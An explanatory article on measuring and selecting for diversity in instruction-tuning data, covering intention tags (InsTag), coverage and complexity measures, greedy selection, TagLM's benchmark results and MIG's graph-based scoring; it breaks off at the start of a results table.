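# Measuring data diversity for instruction tuning: intention tags, sparse autoencoder features and model robustness

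## Instruction tuning and what it means for data to be diverse

Instruction tuning is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence, and a good response. The model then answers requests and can hold a conversation. Instruction tuning is also called supervised fine-tuning, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

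Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described an early version of instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as a request in ordinary language, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To test the method, they grouped the datasets into twelve task types and held one type out, so a model tested on logical inference had not been tuned on any inference datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger but untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

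In a side experiment that bears on diversity, Wei and colleagues tuned models on one type of task, then two, and so on up to seven, and tested each model on three types they had held out. The average score rose with each added type except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. But each new type also added new datasets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more types of task from the effect of more datasets.

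### Large pools, repeated content

Writing instructions by hand is slow, and developers soon had language models do it. For Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 pairs written by people, showed samples of them to an OpenAI model, and asked for more in the same vein. They ended up with 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Four other pools recur in the experiments on data selection:

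- WizardLM holds instructions that a language model has rewritten into harder ones, for instance by adding constraints or steps of reasoning.
- ShareGPT holds conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to publish; about 70,000 of them went into the chatbot of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).
- UltraChat holds more than a million dialogues of several turns, all generated with ChatGPT.
- Tulu 3 is a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI put together from public datasets and newly generated examples for its open models.

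Pools like these contain a lot of near-repetition. The 52,000 Alpaca instructions are all distinct as strings, but many describe almost the same task, and a generator that is shown a few seed examples at a time tends to produce variations on them. Logs of real users presumably repeat because people want similar things. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) starts from the premise that instruction datasets often contain substantial redundancy and many low-quality samples.

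The evidence is mixed on whether more data always helps, which affects how much redundancy matters. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a field that first tried to scale up the number of instructions and later turned to small curated sets. Its most useful finding is that the benefit of more data depends on the ability. In one study it cites, general ability improved with about 1,000 examples and only slowly after that, while mathematical reasoning and code generation kept improving as the data grew. So a small subset can be nearly as good as the whole pool for some purposes and clearly worse for others.

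### The selection problem

A developer has a pool of examples and wants to select a fixed number of them that will yield the best model after training. Trying every subset is infeasible because each trial requires training a model, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from Alpaca's 52,000 has more than 2,000 digits.

The developer also has to choose without seeing the test. A selector that picked examples for their likeness to the test questions would inflate the score without showing that the model had become better in general. Three tests come up repeatedly:

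- MT-Bench poses 80 open-ended questions with a follow-up each, and a strong model such as GPT-4 grades the answers.
- AlpacaEval has a model judge compare each answer with that of a reference model and reports how often the tested model wins.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

The first two depend on the judge. LMSYS, which built MT-Bench after a simpler set of 80 questions for Vicuna, noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

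Without the test, a selector has to rely on something it can compute from the pool. A toy pool makes it easier to see what that might be. Suppose it holds six instructions, each with a correct response, and the budget is three:

1. Sort a list in Python.
2. Sort a list in Java.
3. Write a poem about autumn.
4. Summarise a news article.
5. Solve a quadratic equation.
6. Solve a quadratic equation and explain each step to a child.

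### Quality, complexity and diversity

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, distinguish three properties a selector might look for: quality, complexity and diversity. Quality is roughly correctness and freedom from noise, relative to some task. Complexity is difficulty, or the number of parts an example combines; instruction 6 is more complex than instruction 5. Quality and complexity are both defined for a single example, and a dataset's quality or complexity is usually the average over its examples.

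Havrilla and colleagues describe diversity as the coverage and self-similarity of a dataset and remark that it is difficult to define for one sample. In the toy pool, for example, we can't say how diverse "sort a list in Java" is on its own, because it adds a lot to a set that contains no code but very little to one that already contains the Python version. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argues that the diversity of energy sources or species is likewise a property of the whole system, not of its elements, although advocates of a particular option often speak as if that option were itself diverse.

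A developer can score every example for quality once, sort the pool and keep the top of the list. A fixed ranking doesn't work for diversity, because each example selected changes how much the remaining ones would add to the diversity of the set.

Neither quality nor diversity in a dataset implies the other. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, contrasts accurate but uniform encyclopaedia text with varied but error-prone web text. A strict quality filter may reduce diversity by removing rare kinds of text along with the bad ones. Inconsistent usage also causes confusion. Wu notes that some studies use diversity as an indicator of quality, while others measure it separately.

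### Variety, balance and disparity

"Diverse" still covers several things. Stirling breaks the notion into three components, and recent work on measuring text data has adopted them.

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates variety, balance and disparity with species. Variety is the number of categories present, so a community of 20 species has more variety than one of 10. Balance is how evenly the elements fill those categories, so three species with 100 specimens each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another, so five species of bird and five of insect have more disparity than ten species of insect.

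Grouping the toy pool's instructions by the kind of work they call for gives four categories: coding (two instructions), mathematics (two), writing (one) and summarising (one). Variety is therefore 4. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) combines variety and balance into one figure, the effective number of categories, computed as the exponential of the Shannon entropy. This is the number of equally full categories that would be just as diverse. For the toy pool it is about 3.8, slightly below 4 because the categories are not equally full.

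Variety depends on how the categories are defined. For the same six instructions, it rises to 5 if Python and Java are separate categories and falls to 2 if the only categories are technical and verbal tasks. Stirling argues that every division into categories already rests on a judgement of disparity, meaning a judgement about which differences are large enough to count. In Stirling's view, an ecological community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone is no more reliable as a measure of diversity, since an energy system that draws 90 percent of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three that are more alike.

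Researchers have not used the three components equally. Among 188 papers that measure diversity, Estève and colleagues found 78 that count categories and 52 that average the distances between items, but only 3 cases of a pure balance measure. There is also some doubt about how well the scheme fits language. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the three components in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, but they concede that the scheme requires dividing data into categories and that some properties of text, such as formality, come in degrees.

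### Embeddings and greedy selection

Counting categories requires a person or a model to assign them. The main alternative, which needs no labels, is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a vector, typically several hundred numbers long, that a trained model computes from a text so that similar texts end up close together. A selector can embed every instruction and use the distance between two instructions as a proxy for their disparity. Which texts count as similar depends on what the embedding model learned, so a model trained to recognise writing style will place texts differently from one trained on meaning.

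Whatever the score, the selector still has to find a good subset among an enormous number, and most selectors do it greedily. They start with an empty set, add the example that raises the score most, recompute, and repeat until they reach the budget. If $F(S)$ is the score of a subset $S$, the marginal gain of a further example $x$ is

$$\Delta(x \mid S) = F(S \cup \{x\}) - F(S).$$

In words, it is the score with $x$ minus the score without it.

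Many diversity scores have diminishing returns, which means the gain from adding $x$ never increases as the set grows. This matches the intuition that a model learns less from a second sorting exercise than from the first. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if such a score also starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, greedy selection finds a subset with at least 63 percent of the best possible score for its size. This guarantee covers only the score, so a near-optimal subset is of little use if higher scores do not go with better models.

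Average distance between examples lacks this property, incidentally. Adding a near-duplicate can lower the average, so the 1978 result does not cover it.

### Which three to keep

Grouping the six instructions into four kinds of work does little to show which three are most diverse, because 12 of the 20 possible subsets of three contain three different kinds and therefore tie. A finer count helps. An instruction can belong to several categories at once, and intention tags use the same idea. They are short labels that a language model assigns to each instruction.

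| Instruction | Categories |
|---|---|
| 1. Python sort | sorting, Python |
| 2. Java sort | sorting, Java |
| 3. Poem | poetry, autumn |
| 4. Summary | summarising, news |
| 5. Quadratic | quadratic equations |
| 6. Quadratic for a child | quadratic equations, step-by-step explanation, writing for children |

Suppose we score a subset by the number of distinct categories it covers. Greedy selection first picks instruction 6, which adds three categories. The plain quadratic would have added one at the start but now adds none. Instructions 1 to 4 would each add two, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the selector picks the Python sort, the Java sort would then add only one category, because sorting is already covered, and the poem and the summary tie for the third and last pick. Adding the poem brings the total to seven categories, the most that any three instructions can cover. Five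 subsets reach seven, and all of them include instruction 6.

For disparity, suppose an embedding model gives these distances, where 0 means identical and 1 means very far apart. The numbers are made up but plausible.

| | Java | Poem | Summary | Quadratic | Quadratic for a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Java | | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Poem | | | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
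| Summary | | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quadratic | | | | | 0.2 |

The subset with the largest average distance, 0.80, now consists of one of the two sorting instructions, the poem and the plain quadratic (instruction 5). Replacing the plain quadratic with the version for a child (instruction 6) lowers the average to 0.77, because an explanation in simple words is closer to the poem, but raises the number of categories from five to seven. So a selector that maximises variety always keeps instruction 6, while one that maximises disparity chooses instruction 5 instead.

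In this case the category count looks like the better guide to diversity, since instruction 6 asks for everything that instruction 5 does and more. In other cases, average distance is the better guide. Python sort, Java sort and poem together cover five categories, as do Python sort, poem and plain quadratic. But the average distance is lower in the first set (0.63 against 0.80) because the two sorts are nearly the same exercise.

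Average distance also misses some differences in diversity, as van Dam shows with an example of three industries that each employ three occupations. In one version, all three industries share a single occupation, so there are seven occupations in total. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, so there are six. Any two industries are equally similar in both versions, so every measure based on pairwise similarity gives the same result, even though the first version has one more occupation.

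## Intention tags and the InsTag method

Developers' pools hold hundreds of thousands of instructions, too many to categorize by hand, and nobody knows in advance everything that users ask for. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced InsTag, a method that uses ChatGPT to give every instruction a set of intention tags. They use the tags to measure how diverse and complex a dataset is, and then to select a subset of it.

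Lu and colleagues at Alibaba tested InsTag on LLaMA and LLaMA-2, two model families Meta released in 2023. The conference version, *#INSTAG* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), used the same models and added tests with different amounts of data. Both families are far weaker than the models of 2026, so a selection method that helped them may help newer models less, or not at all.

### Open-ended tagging

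Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT write its own tags because they thought a fixed list of categories, though it would have kept the tags consistent, was too rigid for open-ended chat. They showed ChatGPT one instruction at a time and asked it to tag the instruction's main intentions and briefly explain each tag. The prompt gave "Spelling and Grammar Check" and "Cosplay" as sample tags. In multi-turn conversations, ChatGPT tagged each user message separately.

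ChatGPT tagged a request to list three healthy breakfast foods with *food recommendation*, *quantity* and *health*. "Intention" is used loosely here, because a tag can name the task, the subject or a constraint on the answer. ChatGPT tagged a longer request, for a blog's server code, with *web development*, *CRUD operation* (creating, reading, updating and deleting records), *JSON data format* and *error handling*.

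Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 17 public datasets, including Alpaca, ShareGPT, UltraChat, WizardLM and several collections of mathematics and code. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 distinct tags. (Elsewhere they put the number at over 12,000, but the higher figure is more plausible, because open-ended labelling usually yields a great many labels that occur once or twice.)

### Four clean-up stages

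The raw tags were too messy to count. ChatGPT wrote the same tag in different ways, made some tags much more specific than others, and often gave two tags for one property. Lu and colleagues cleaned the tags in four stages.

| Stage | Effect | Distinct tags left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | | over 100,000 |
| Frequency filtering | drops tags that occur fewer than 20 times | 8,541 |
| Rule aggregation | merges variants in spelling and word form | 7,157 |
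| Semantic aggregation | merges tags with nearly the same meaning | 6,587 |
| Association aggregation | merges tags that almost always occur together | about 6,600 by their rounded figure |

Frequency filtering removes more than nine in ten of the distinct tags. Many of these are presumably one-off wordings, but the filter also removes any intention that is really rare, so a dataset's most unusual requests don't count towards its measured diversity. Filtering before merging makes this a little worse. If ChatGPT labelled one intention in three different ways, 15 times each, the filter would remove all three labels before the later stages could merge them, although the intention occurs 45 times.

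Rule aggregation puts all tags in lower case, replaces special characters with spaces and reduces words to their stems. This turns "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" into a single tag.

For semantic aggregation, Lu and colleagues embedded each tag with PhraseBERT, a model built for short phrases, and grouped the embeddings with DBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points. For example, they merged "request for information" and "additional information request" into "information request". They give the threshold as a minimum similarity of 0.05, but it is presumably a maximum distance, since a similarity threshold that low would merge almost all the tags. This stage removed only 570 tags, so tags with overlapping meanings probably remain.

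Association aggregation merges tags that differ in meaning but that ChatGPT tends to assign together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". Lu and colleagues used the FP-Growth algorithm to search for rules of the form "instructions with tag A also have tag B". They kept a rule if at least 40 instructions supported it and it held for at least 99 percent of the instructions with tag A. They found 1,772 rules and used them to merge tags. Without this step, a mathematics question would look more complex than it is, because ChatGPT would have described it twice.

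### How accurate the tags are

Lu and colleagues checked the tags for precision and consistency. An instruction passes the precision check only if all its tags apply to it. A tag passes the consistency check if it keeps the same meaning across a random set of instructions that carry it. GPT-4 judged 2,000 cases for each check and accepted 96.1 percent for precision and 86.6 percent for consistency.

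Three people also judged 40 of these 4,000 cases, and their majority vote accepted all of them. But the sample is so small that, if 20 of the 40 concerned precision, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

To test whether the judges would notice errors, Lu and colleagues created faulty cases by swapping in similar but wrong tags or adding instructions that did not belong. Both GPT-4 and the human judges caught most of the errors. GPT-4 accepted 6.1 percent of the faulty precision cases and 7.8 percent of the faulty consistency cases, while the human judges accepted none of the precision cases and 14.3 percent of the consistency cases.

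Lu and colleagues also report strong agreement between GPT-4 and the human majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for precision and 0.75 for consistency. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it can't rise above zero when one judge accepts everything. The human majority accepted all 40 original cases, so the two values presumably include the spoiled cases, which are easier to agree on.

Neither check detects missing tags. An instruction with five intentions and one correct tag would pass the precision check but get too low a complexity score. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happens, because ChatGPT may not list every applicable tag and the clean-up removes some. *From Tags to Trees* (2026) argues that InsTag captures mostly coarse intentions and misses the particular entities, contexts and constraints in complex instructions. The prompt's wording may be part of the cause. Lu and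 colleagues describe their tags as fine-grained, but they asked ChatGPT for "coarse-grained tags".

ChatGPT was also expensive to run on large pools, so Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to reproduce the cleaned tags, using about 770,000 tagged examples. Anyone can download the resulting English-language model, OFA-Sys' *InsTagger*. Its F1 score on held-out examples was 31.8 percent. F1 combines the share of its tags that are right with the share of the reference tags that it finds. The score rises to 73.4 percent if tags with nearly the same meaning also count as matches. The model therefore tags most instructions with roughly the right meaning but often uses different words, which is a problem for a method that counts distinct tags.

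### Diversity as coverage, complexity as a count

Write $T_x$ for the tags of an instruction $x$ and $T$ for the set of all known tags. Lu and colleagues define the diversity of a dataset $S$ as its tag coverage, and its complexity as the average number of tags per instruction:

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in S} T_x\right|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{complexity}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} |T_x|.$$

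The six-instruction pool has ten tags if we treat its categories as tags. The Python sort, the poem and the quadratic for a child together have seven of them, so their coverage is 70 percent and their complexity is 7/3, or about 2.3. The two sorts and the plain quadratic have a coverage of 40 percent and a complexity of about 1.7.

In Stirling's terms, coverage measures variety but not balance or disparity. A tag that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ten thousand times, and two tags with nearly the same meaning count as much as two unrelated ones. Coverage does meet the conditions of the 1978 guarantee for greedy selection.

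The two measures are not independent, which complicates the experiments. At a fixed number of examples, instructions with more tags tend to cover more of the tag set, so choosing examples for complexity usually increases coverage too.

The measures give sensible results when used to describe datasets. WizardLM's rewritten version of Alpaca has higher coverage and more tags per instruction than Alpaca itself, as expected, since the rewriting makes instructions harder. Math and code datasets have low coverage but fairly many tags per instruction. ShareGPT contains 99 percent of Alpaca's tags, while Alpaca contains only 60 percent of ShareGPT's. OpenChat, a selection of 8,000 ShareGPT conversations with GPT-4, contains 68 percent of ShareGPT's tags. Alpaca is more than six times as large as OpenChat, which suggests that many of its 52,000 instructions repeat one another.

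Lu and colleagues also observed that models trained on datasets with high coverage and complexity did well on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence that those properties caused the success, since the datasets also differ in size and response quality.

### Complexity-first diverse sampling

To select a subset, Lu and colleagues use an algorithm they call complexity-first diverse sampling:

1. Sort the pool by number of tags, with the most heavily tagged instructions first.
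2. Start with an empty record of covered tags.
3. Go down the list. Take an instruction if it has at least one tag that is not yet in the record, and add its tags to the record. Otherwise skip it.
4. If the list ends before the budget is full, empty the record and go through the remaining instructions again from the top.

In the six-instruction pool, the quadratic for a child comes first with three tags. The two sorts, the poem and the summary follow with two each, and the plain quadratic is last with one. Suppose ties keep their original order and the budget is three instructions. The algorithm takes the quadratic for a child, then the Python sort, which adds *sorting* and *Python*. It takes the Java sort next because one new tag is enough, and *Java* is new even though *sorting* is already covered. The algorithm then stops, with six tags covered.

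Greedy selection covered seven tags on the same pool because it compares the candidates at every step, so it selected the poem over the Java sort. Complexity-first sampling accepts the next instruction that adds a new tag, without comparing candidates. This makes it much faster on a large pool but lets in near-duplicates that differ in one tag.

The reset matters once the budget is larger. With a budget of six, the first pass also selects the poem and the summary, but it skips the plain quadratic, whose only tag is already covered. The algorithm reaches the end of the list with only five instructions selected, so it empties the record of covered tags and starts a second pass. *Quadratic equations* then counts as new again, and the algorithm selects the plain quadratic.

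That result is trivial because the budget equals the size of the pool. Now suppose that every instruction also has a paraphrase with identical tags, so the pool grows to twelve while the budget stays at six. The first pass takes the same five instructions and skips all the paraphrases. After the reset, the algorithm starts again from the top of the list and takes the paraphrase of the instruction about the quadratic for a child. That fills the budget, so the sixth selection is a near-copy of the first.

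A complete first pass covers every tag in the pool, because the algorithm never skips an instruction that has an uncovered tag. Later passes can't raise coverage, but they give tags more examples, which may improve the balance. They mostly add complex instructions, because each pass starts with the remaining instructions that have the most tags.

### The 6,000-example models

Lu and colleagues applied the algorithm to a pool of 306,044 examples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT, which together contain 6,398 tags. They selected 6,000 examples and used them to tune the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, producing a model they call TagLM. The table compares TagLM with other models built on the same LLaMA.

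| Model | Training examples | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TagLM | 6,000 | 6.44 | 75.8 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 125,000 | 6.39 | 82.1 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 6.35 | 75.3 |
| OpenChat v1 | 8,000 | 5.22 | 80.9 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 4.53 | 21.9 |

TagLM matched Vicuna on MT-Bench with about a twentieth of the data, but did not clearly beat it. GPT-4 graded TagLM's answers three times and gave average scores of 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38, the lowest of which was just below Vicuna's score. The variation between these scores reflects only the randomness of the judge. Training the model again on the same data could also change the score.

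The ranking of these models depends a lot on the test. On AlpacaEval, TagLM was clearly behind Vicuna, and also behind OpenChat, which did badly on MT-Bench. Within MT-Bench, TagLM beat Vicuna at extracting information from texts (about 6.4 against 5.6) but lost at reasoning (about 5.0 against 5.9) and writing (about 8.5 against 9.3). Lu and colleagues suggest that some abilities need only a small amount of varied data, while reasoning and writing may keep benefiting from more.

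Vicuna was trained only on ShareGPT data and with its developers' own recipe, so a model trained on Lu and colleagues' whole pool is a cleaner comparison. That model scored 6.21 on MT-Bench, 0.23 points below TagLM, which was trained on a fiftieth of the pool.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of examples the algorithm selected. The score was 5.92 with 3,000 examples, 6.33 with 5,000, 6.44 with 6,000, 6.34 with 10,000 and 6.31 with 16,000. The headline score of 6.44 is therefore the best of five results on the test itself, and may be slightly inflated. The advantage over a random subset of equal size is also unstable, at 0.68 points with 6,000 examples but 0.07 with 10,000.

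Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on the same 6,000 examples gave a score of 6.55. Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2, which Meta also trained on human preferences, scored 6.65.

### Did diversity produce the result?

The selected set covers 100 percent of the pool's tags, against about 72 percent for a random set of the same size. The selected examples are also more complex, with 16.56 tags on average against 4.48 in the pool as a whole. Because the algorithm increased complexity far more than coverage, the good score may not be due to the extra coverage.

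An average of 16.56 tags seems too high for a single request, given that the one about breakfast foods has three. Lu and colleagues label the quantity as tags per session in their plots, so they probably added up the tags over all the turns of a conversation. If so, sorting by number of tags favours long conversations, and the 6,000 selected examples contain much more text than 6,000 random ones. A model trained on them might improve simply because it has more text to learn from.

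Lu and colleagues ran two further tests to separate coverage from complexity. To test complexity, they drew ten subsets of 6,000 examples, all with full coverage, that averaged from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per example. Scores, plotted on a scale from 5.8 to 6.5, generally rose with the average number of tags, although subsets often scored lower than neighbouring ones with fewer tags. All ten scored higher than the random subset.

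To test diversity, they held complexity at about 5 tags per query and varied coverage. They first collected examples that added new tags until they reached the target coverage, then filled the rest of the 6,000-example subset with examples that added none. Scores again rose overall, but the plot's scale runs only from 5.60 to 5.85, and scores were flat between about 50 and 90 percent coverage. A random subset with 71.9 percent coverage did about as well as the constructed subset with 70 percent.

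The flat stretch covers most of the range a developer would care about, since a random sample of this pool already lies in the middle of it. In the 2023 version, Lu and colleagues suggest that the tags may not all matter equally for diversity, and point out that *software development* is closer in meaning to *C++ programming* than to *information retrieval*. Coverage does not measure such differences in meaning (disparity). Noise is another possible explanation, since the three gradings of TagLM differed by up to 0.11 points, nearly half the height of the coverage plot.

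Comparing the two tests shows roughly how much coverage and complexity each contributed. With 6,000 examples, scores reached about 5.85 at high coverage and 5 tags per query, and 6.44 at full coverage and 16.56 tags per query. Random selection gave 5.76. So of the 0.68 points that TagLM gained over random selection, perhaps 0.1 came from coverage and the rest from complexity or something correlated with it, such as length.

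Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the two measures independently in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* and obtained a result more favourable to diversity. They also tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 6,000 examples, which they selected from one of two pools. The first pool combined the same sources as Lu and colleagues' pool, and the second contained simpler, more repetitive data such as Alpaca. They selected either the examples with the most tags or each example that added a new tag. The table gives MT-Bench scores, with the score for random selection in brackets.

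| Selection rule | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most tags | 6.18 (5.84) | 4.98 (4.93) |
| Adds a new tag | 6.10 (5.82) | 4.46 (4.34) |

On the stronger pool, the diversity rule gained 0.28 points, almost as much as the complexity rule's 0.34. This doesn't completely isolate diversity, because an example with many tags is more likely to include a new one. On the weaker pool, neither rule helped much. The two random baselines for the weaker pool differ by 0.59 points, more than any gain in the table. The setups may have differed in some detail, but gains of 0.05 or 0.12 are weak evidence.

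Liu and colleagues also rebuilt TagLM with the downloadable tagger. Their version scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection, a gain of 0.25 points instead of 0.68. On AlpacaEval it scored 72.8 percent, slightly below the 73.9 percent for random selection. The small tagger's lower accuracy may explain some of the shortfall, and differences in training may explain the rest.

### Qwen2, Llama 3 and later uses

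Two major developers adopted InsTag within a year. The Qwen team at Alibaba, where the method originated, used it to prepare training data for Qwen2. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team ran InsTag on a large collection of instructions to obtain a catalogue of tags, which people corrected by hand. The team then selected instructions for tag diversity, semantic richness, complexity and completeness of intent. Qwen models made the selected instructions harder by adding constraints, and annotators ranked several candidate responses to each one. The final instruction-tuning set had more than 500,000 examples.

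Qwen2's use of the tags is close to what Lu and colleagues proposed, although with half a million examples rather than 6,000. The Qwen team doesn't report a comparison with and without the tags, so the tags' contribution to Qwen2's performance is unknown.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes using intention tags only to measure complexity. Llama 3 70B tagged the intentions in each prompt, and Meta assumed that more intentions meant a more complex prompt. The number of tags was one of two difficulty scores. For the other, Llama 3 rated the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale.

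To remove redundancy, Meta clustered the dialogues by their embeddings, sorted each cluster by quality score times difficulty score, and went down each list, keeping a dialogue only if it was not too similar to those already seen in its cluster. Lu and colleagues used tags for both purposes, while Meta kept the tag count but replaced tag coverage with a measure of distance. This fits the results above, in which the number of tags mattered more than coverage, though Meta doesn't give that as its reason.

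Other researchers have used tags to write new instructions. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025) extracts tags from an instruction as Lu and colleagues did, adds more tags, and has a model write a harder instruction from the longer list. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a similar tagging system in Chinese and English, in which language models group the cleaned tags into broader domains. This grouping shows the developers where a dataset has gaps, which they can then fill by generating instructions.

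Tags can also measure data produced by other means. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) tagged 100 programming instructions before and after a language model rewrote them to be harder. The average number of tags rose from 4.06 to 4.55, and the number of unique tags per instruction rose from 1.95 to 2.37. The trained model's score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, rose from 57.9 to 64.0. Both tag measures again rose together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. "Diversity" here means unique tags per instruction, which differs from Lu and colleagues' coverage.

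InsTag has since become a standard baseline for new selectors, including those based on sparse autoencoders, but its setup varies between studies. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025), for example, treats InsTag's complexity and diversity as two separate baselines. It sets the frequency filter at 5 occurrences for complexity, which leaves 1,948 tags, and at 1 for diversity. Lu and colleagues had used 20. Because the filter determines which tags remain, 80 percent coverage may describe quite different datasets in different studies.

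## Organising tags into graphs and trees

Tag coverage doesn't account for how similar tags are or how good the examples are. One example covers a tag even if its response is wrong, and a second example with the same tags adds nothing, even if it is much better.

Two later methods address both problems. *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects similar tags in a graph, and *From Tags to Trees* describes TAGS, a method that arranges more specific tags in a tree. Both replace the count of covered tags with a score in which each tag's coverage increases gradually.

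### Filling tags instead of ticking them off

Give every example $x$ a quality score $s_x$, and let it add that amount to each of its tags. As before, $T_x$ is the set of tags of $x$, and $T$ is the set of all tags. The amount that tag $t$ has received from a subset $S$, and the score of the subset, are

$$z_t(S) = \sum_{x \in S,\ t \in T_x} s_x, \qquad F(S) = \sum_{t \in T} \varphi\big(z_t(S)\big).$$

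Here $\varphi$ is an increasing, concave function with $\varphi(0)=0$. Concave means that its slope never rises, so a tag's first examples add more to the score than later ones.

Bilmes and Bai (2017) show in *Deep Submodular Functions* that many familiar diversity scores have this form, including the count used in tag coverage. If every $s_x$ is 1 and $\varphi(z)=\min(z,1)$, then $F(S)$ is the number of covered tags. At the opposite extreme, if $\varphi(z)=z$, each example adds its quality times its number of tags, whatever else is in the subset, so $F$ does not reward diversity. Other concave functions fall between these extremes, and all of them meet the conditions of the 1978 guarantee for greedy selection.

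Take the square root as $\varphi$, and suppose the subset holds only the Python sort from the toy pool, with tags *sorting* and *Python* and a quality of 4. The candidate is the Java sort, with tags *sorting* and *Java* and a quality of 5. Its marginal gain is

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sqrt{4+5}-\sqrt{4}}_{\text{sorting}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{5}-\sqrt{0}}_{\text{Java}} = 1 + 2.24 = 3.24.$$

The Java sort would have had a gain of $2\sqrt{5}$, or 4.47, in an empty subset, so sharing a tag reduces its gain by 1.24. A poem with a quality of only 3 but two new tags would have a gain of $2\sqrt{3}$, or 3.46. Greedy selection therefore takes the poem, although the Java sort has the higher quality.

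### MIG: a graph of similar tags

MIG (maximizing information gain) starts from InsTag's tags, which Chen and colleagues obtained with the downloadable tagger. They embedded each tag and linked tags whose similarity was at least 0.9. MIG's quality scores come from DEITA, a selector by Liu and colleagues with trained scorers for quality and complexity, so "quality" in MIG includes some complexity.

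Chen and colleagues call the amount that an example adds to its tags information, and let it spread along the links. If $w_{pq}$ is the similarity of linked tags $p$ and $q$ (and 0 for unlinked tags), the share that $p$ passes to $q$ is

$$a_{pq} = \frac{\alpha\, w_{pq}}{1 + \alpha \sum_{k \neq p} w_{pk}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly information spreads. Tag $p$ keeps the rest, which we can write as $a_{pp}$. The amount in tag $q$ is then

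$$z_q(S) = \sum_{x \in S} s_x \sum_{p \in T_x} a_{pq},$$

and the score is again the sum of $\varphi(z_q(S))$ over all tags.

With $\alpha = 1$, the value Chen and colleagues chose, a tag with one neighbour at similarity 0.9 keeps 53 percent of its information and passes the rest to that neighbour. If *Python* and *Java* are linked this way, the Java sort's gain falls from 3.24 to 2.42, because the Python sort has already passed some information to *Java*. The score therefore partly accounts for disparity.

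As a side effect, spreading gives examples whose tags have many neighbours an initial advantage over examples with isolated tags, because a concave function gives a higher value to the same total when it is spread over more tags. When the subset is empty, for example, the link raises the value of the Java sort from 4.47 to 5.40.

To select quickly from a large pool, Chen and colleagues approximate each candidate's gain. They multiply the information the candidate would add to each tag by the current slope of $\varphi$ at that tag, sum over the tags, and take the candidate with the largest total. The slope falls as a tag fills, so this overstates the gains, most of all for tags that are nearly empty. The 1978 guarantee applies to exact gains, so it doesn't strictly cover this approximation.

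Chen and colleagues tried several functions for $\varphi$ and got the best results with $\varphi(z)=z^{0.8}$, which is much closer to a straight line than the square root is. With this function, a tag that already holds 100 times as much information as another still gains 40 percent as much from the next example. In the toy pool (without the link), the Java sort would gain 6.39 and the poem only 4.82, reversing the earlier choice. So the best version of MIG gives fairly little weight to diversity and a lot to quality and the number of tags.

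Measurements of the selected data support the same conclusion. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared subsets of 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. MIG's subset had a higher average quality score than a random one (4.60 against 3.85) but a lower effective rank (149 against 156), which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. By this measure MIG's subset was slightly less diverse, though embeddings may miss differences that tags pick up. The comparison comes from a paper promoting a competing selector.

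### MIG's results on Tulu 3

Chen and colleagues selected 50,000 of the roughly 939,000 examples in Tulu 3 and tuned three base models on them. They evaluated the models on six tests with checkable answers: ARC (science questions), BBH (reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and IFEval. Three more tests rely on a model judge: AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users. The table gives the mean of the two group averages, out of 100. QDIT selects examples by combining quality scores with distances between embeddings.

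| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
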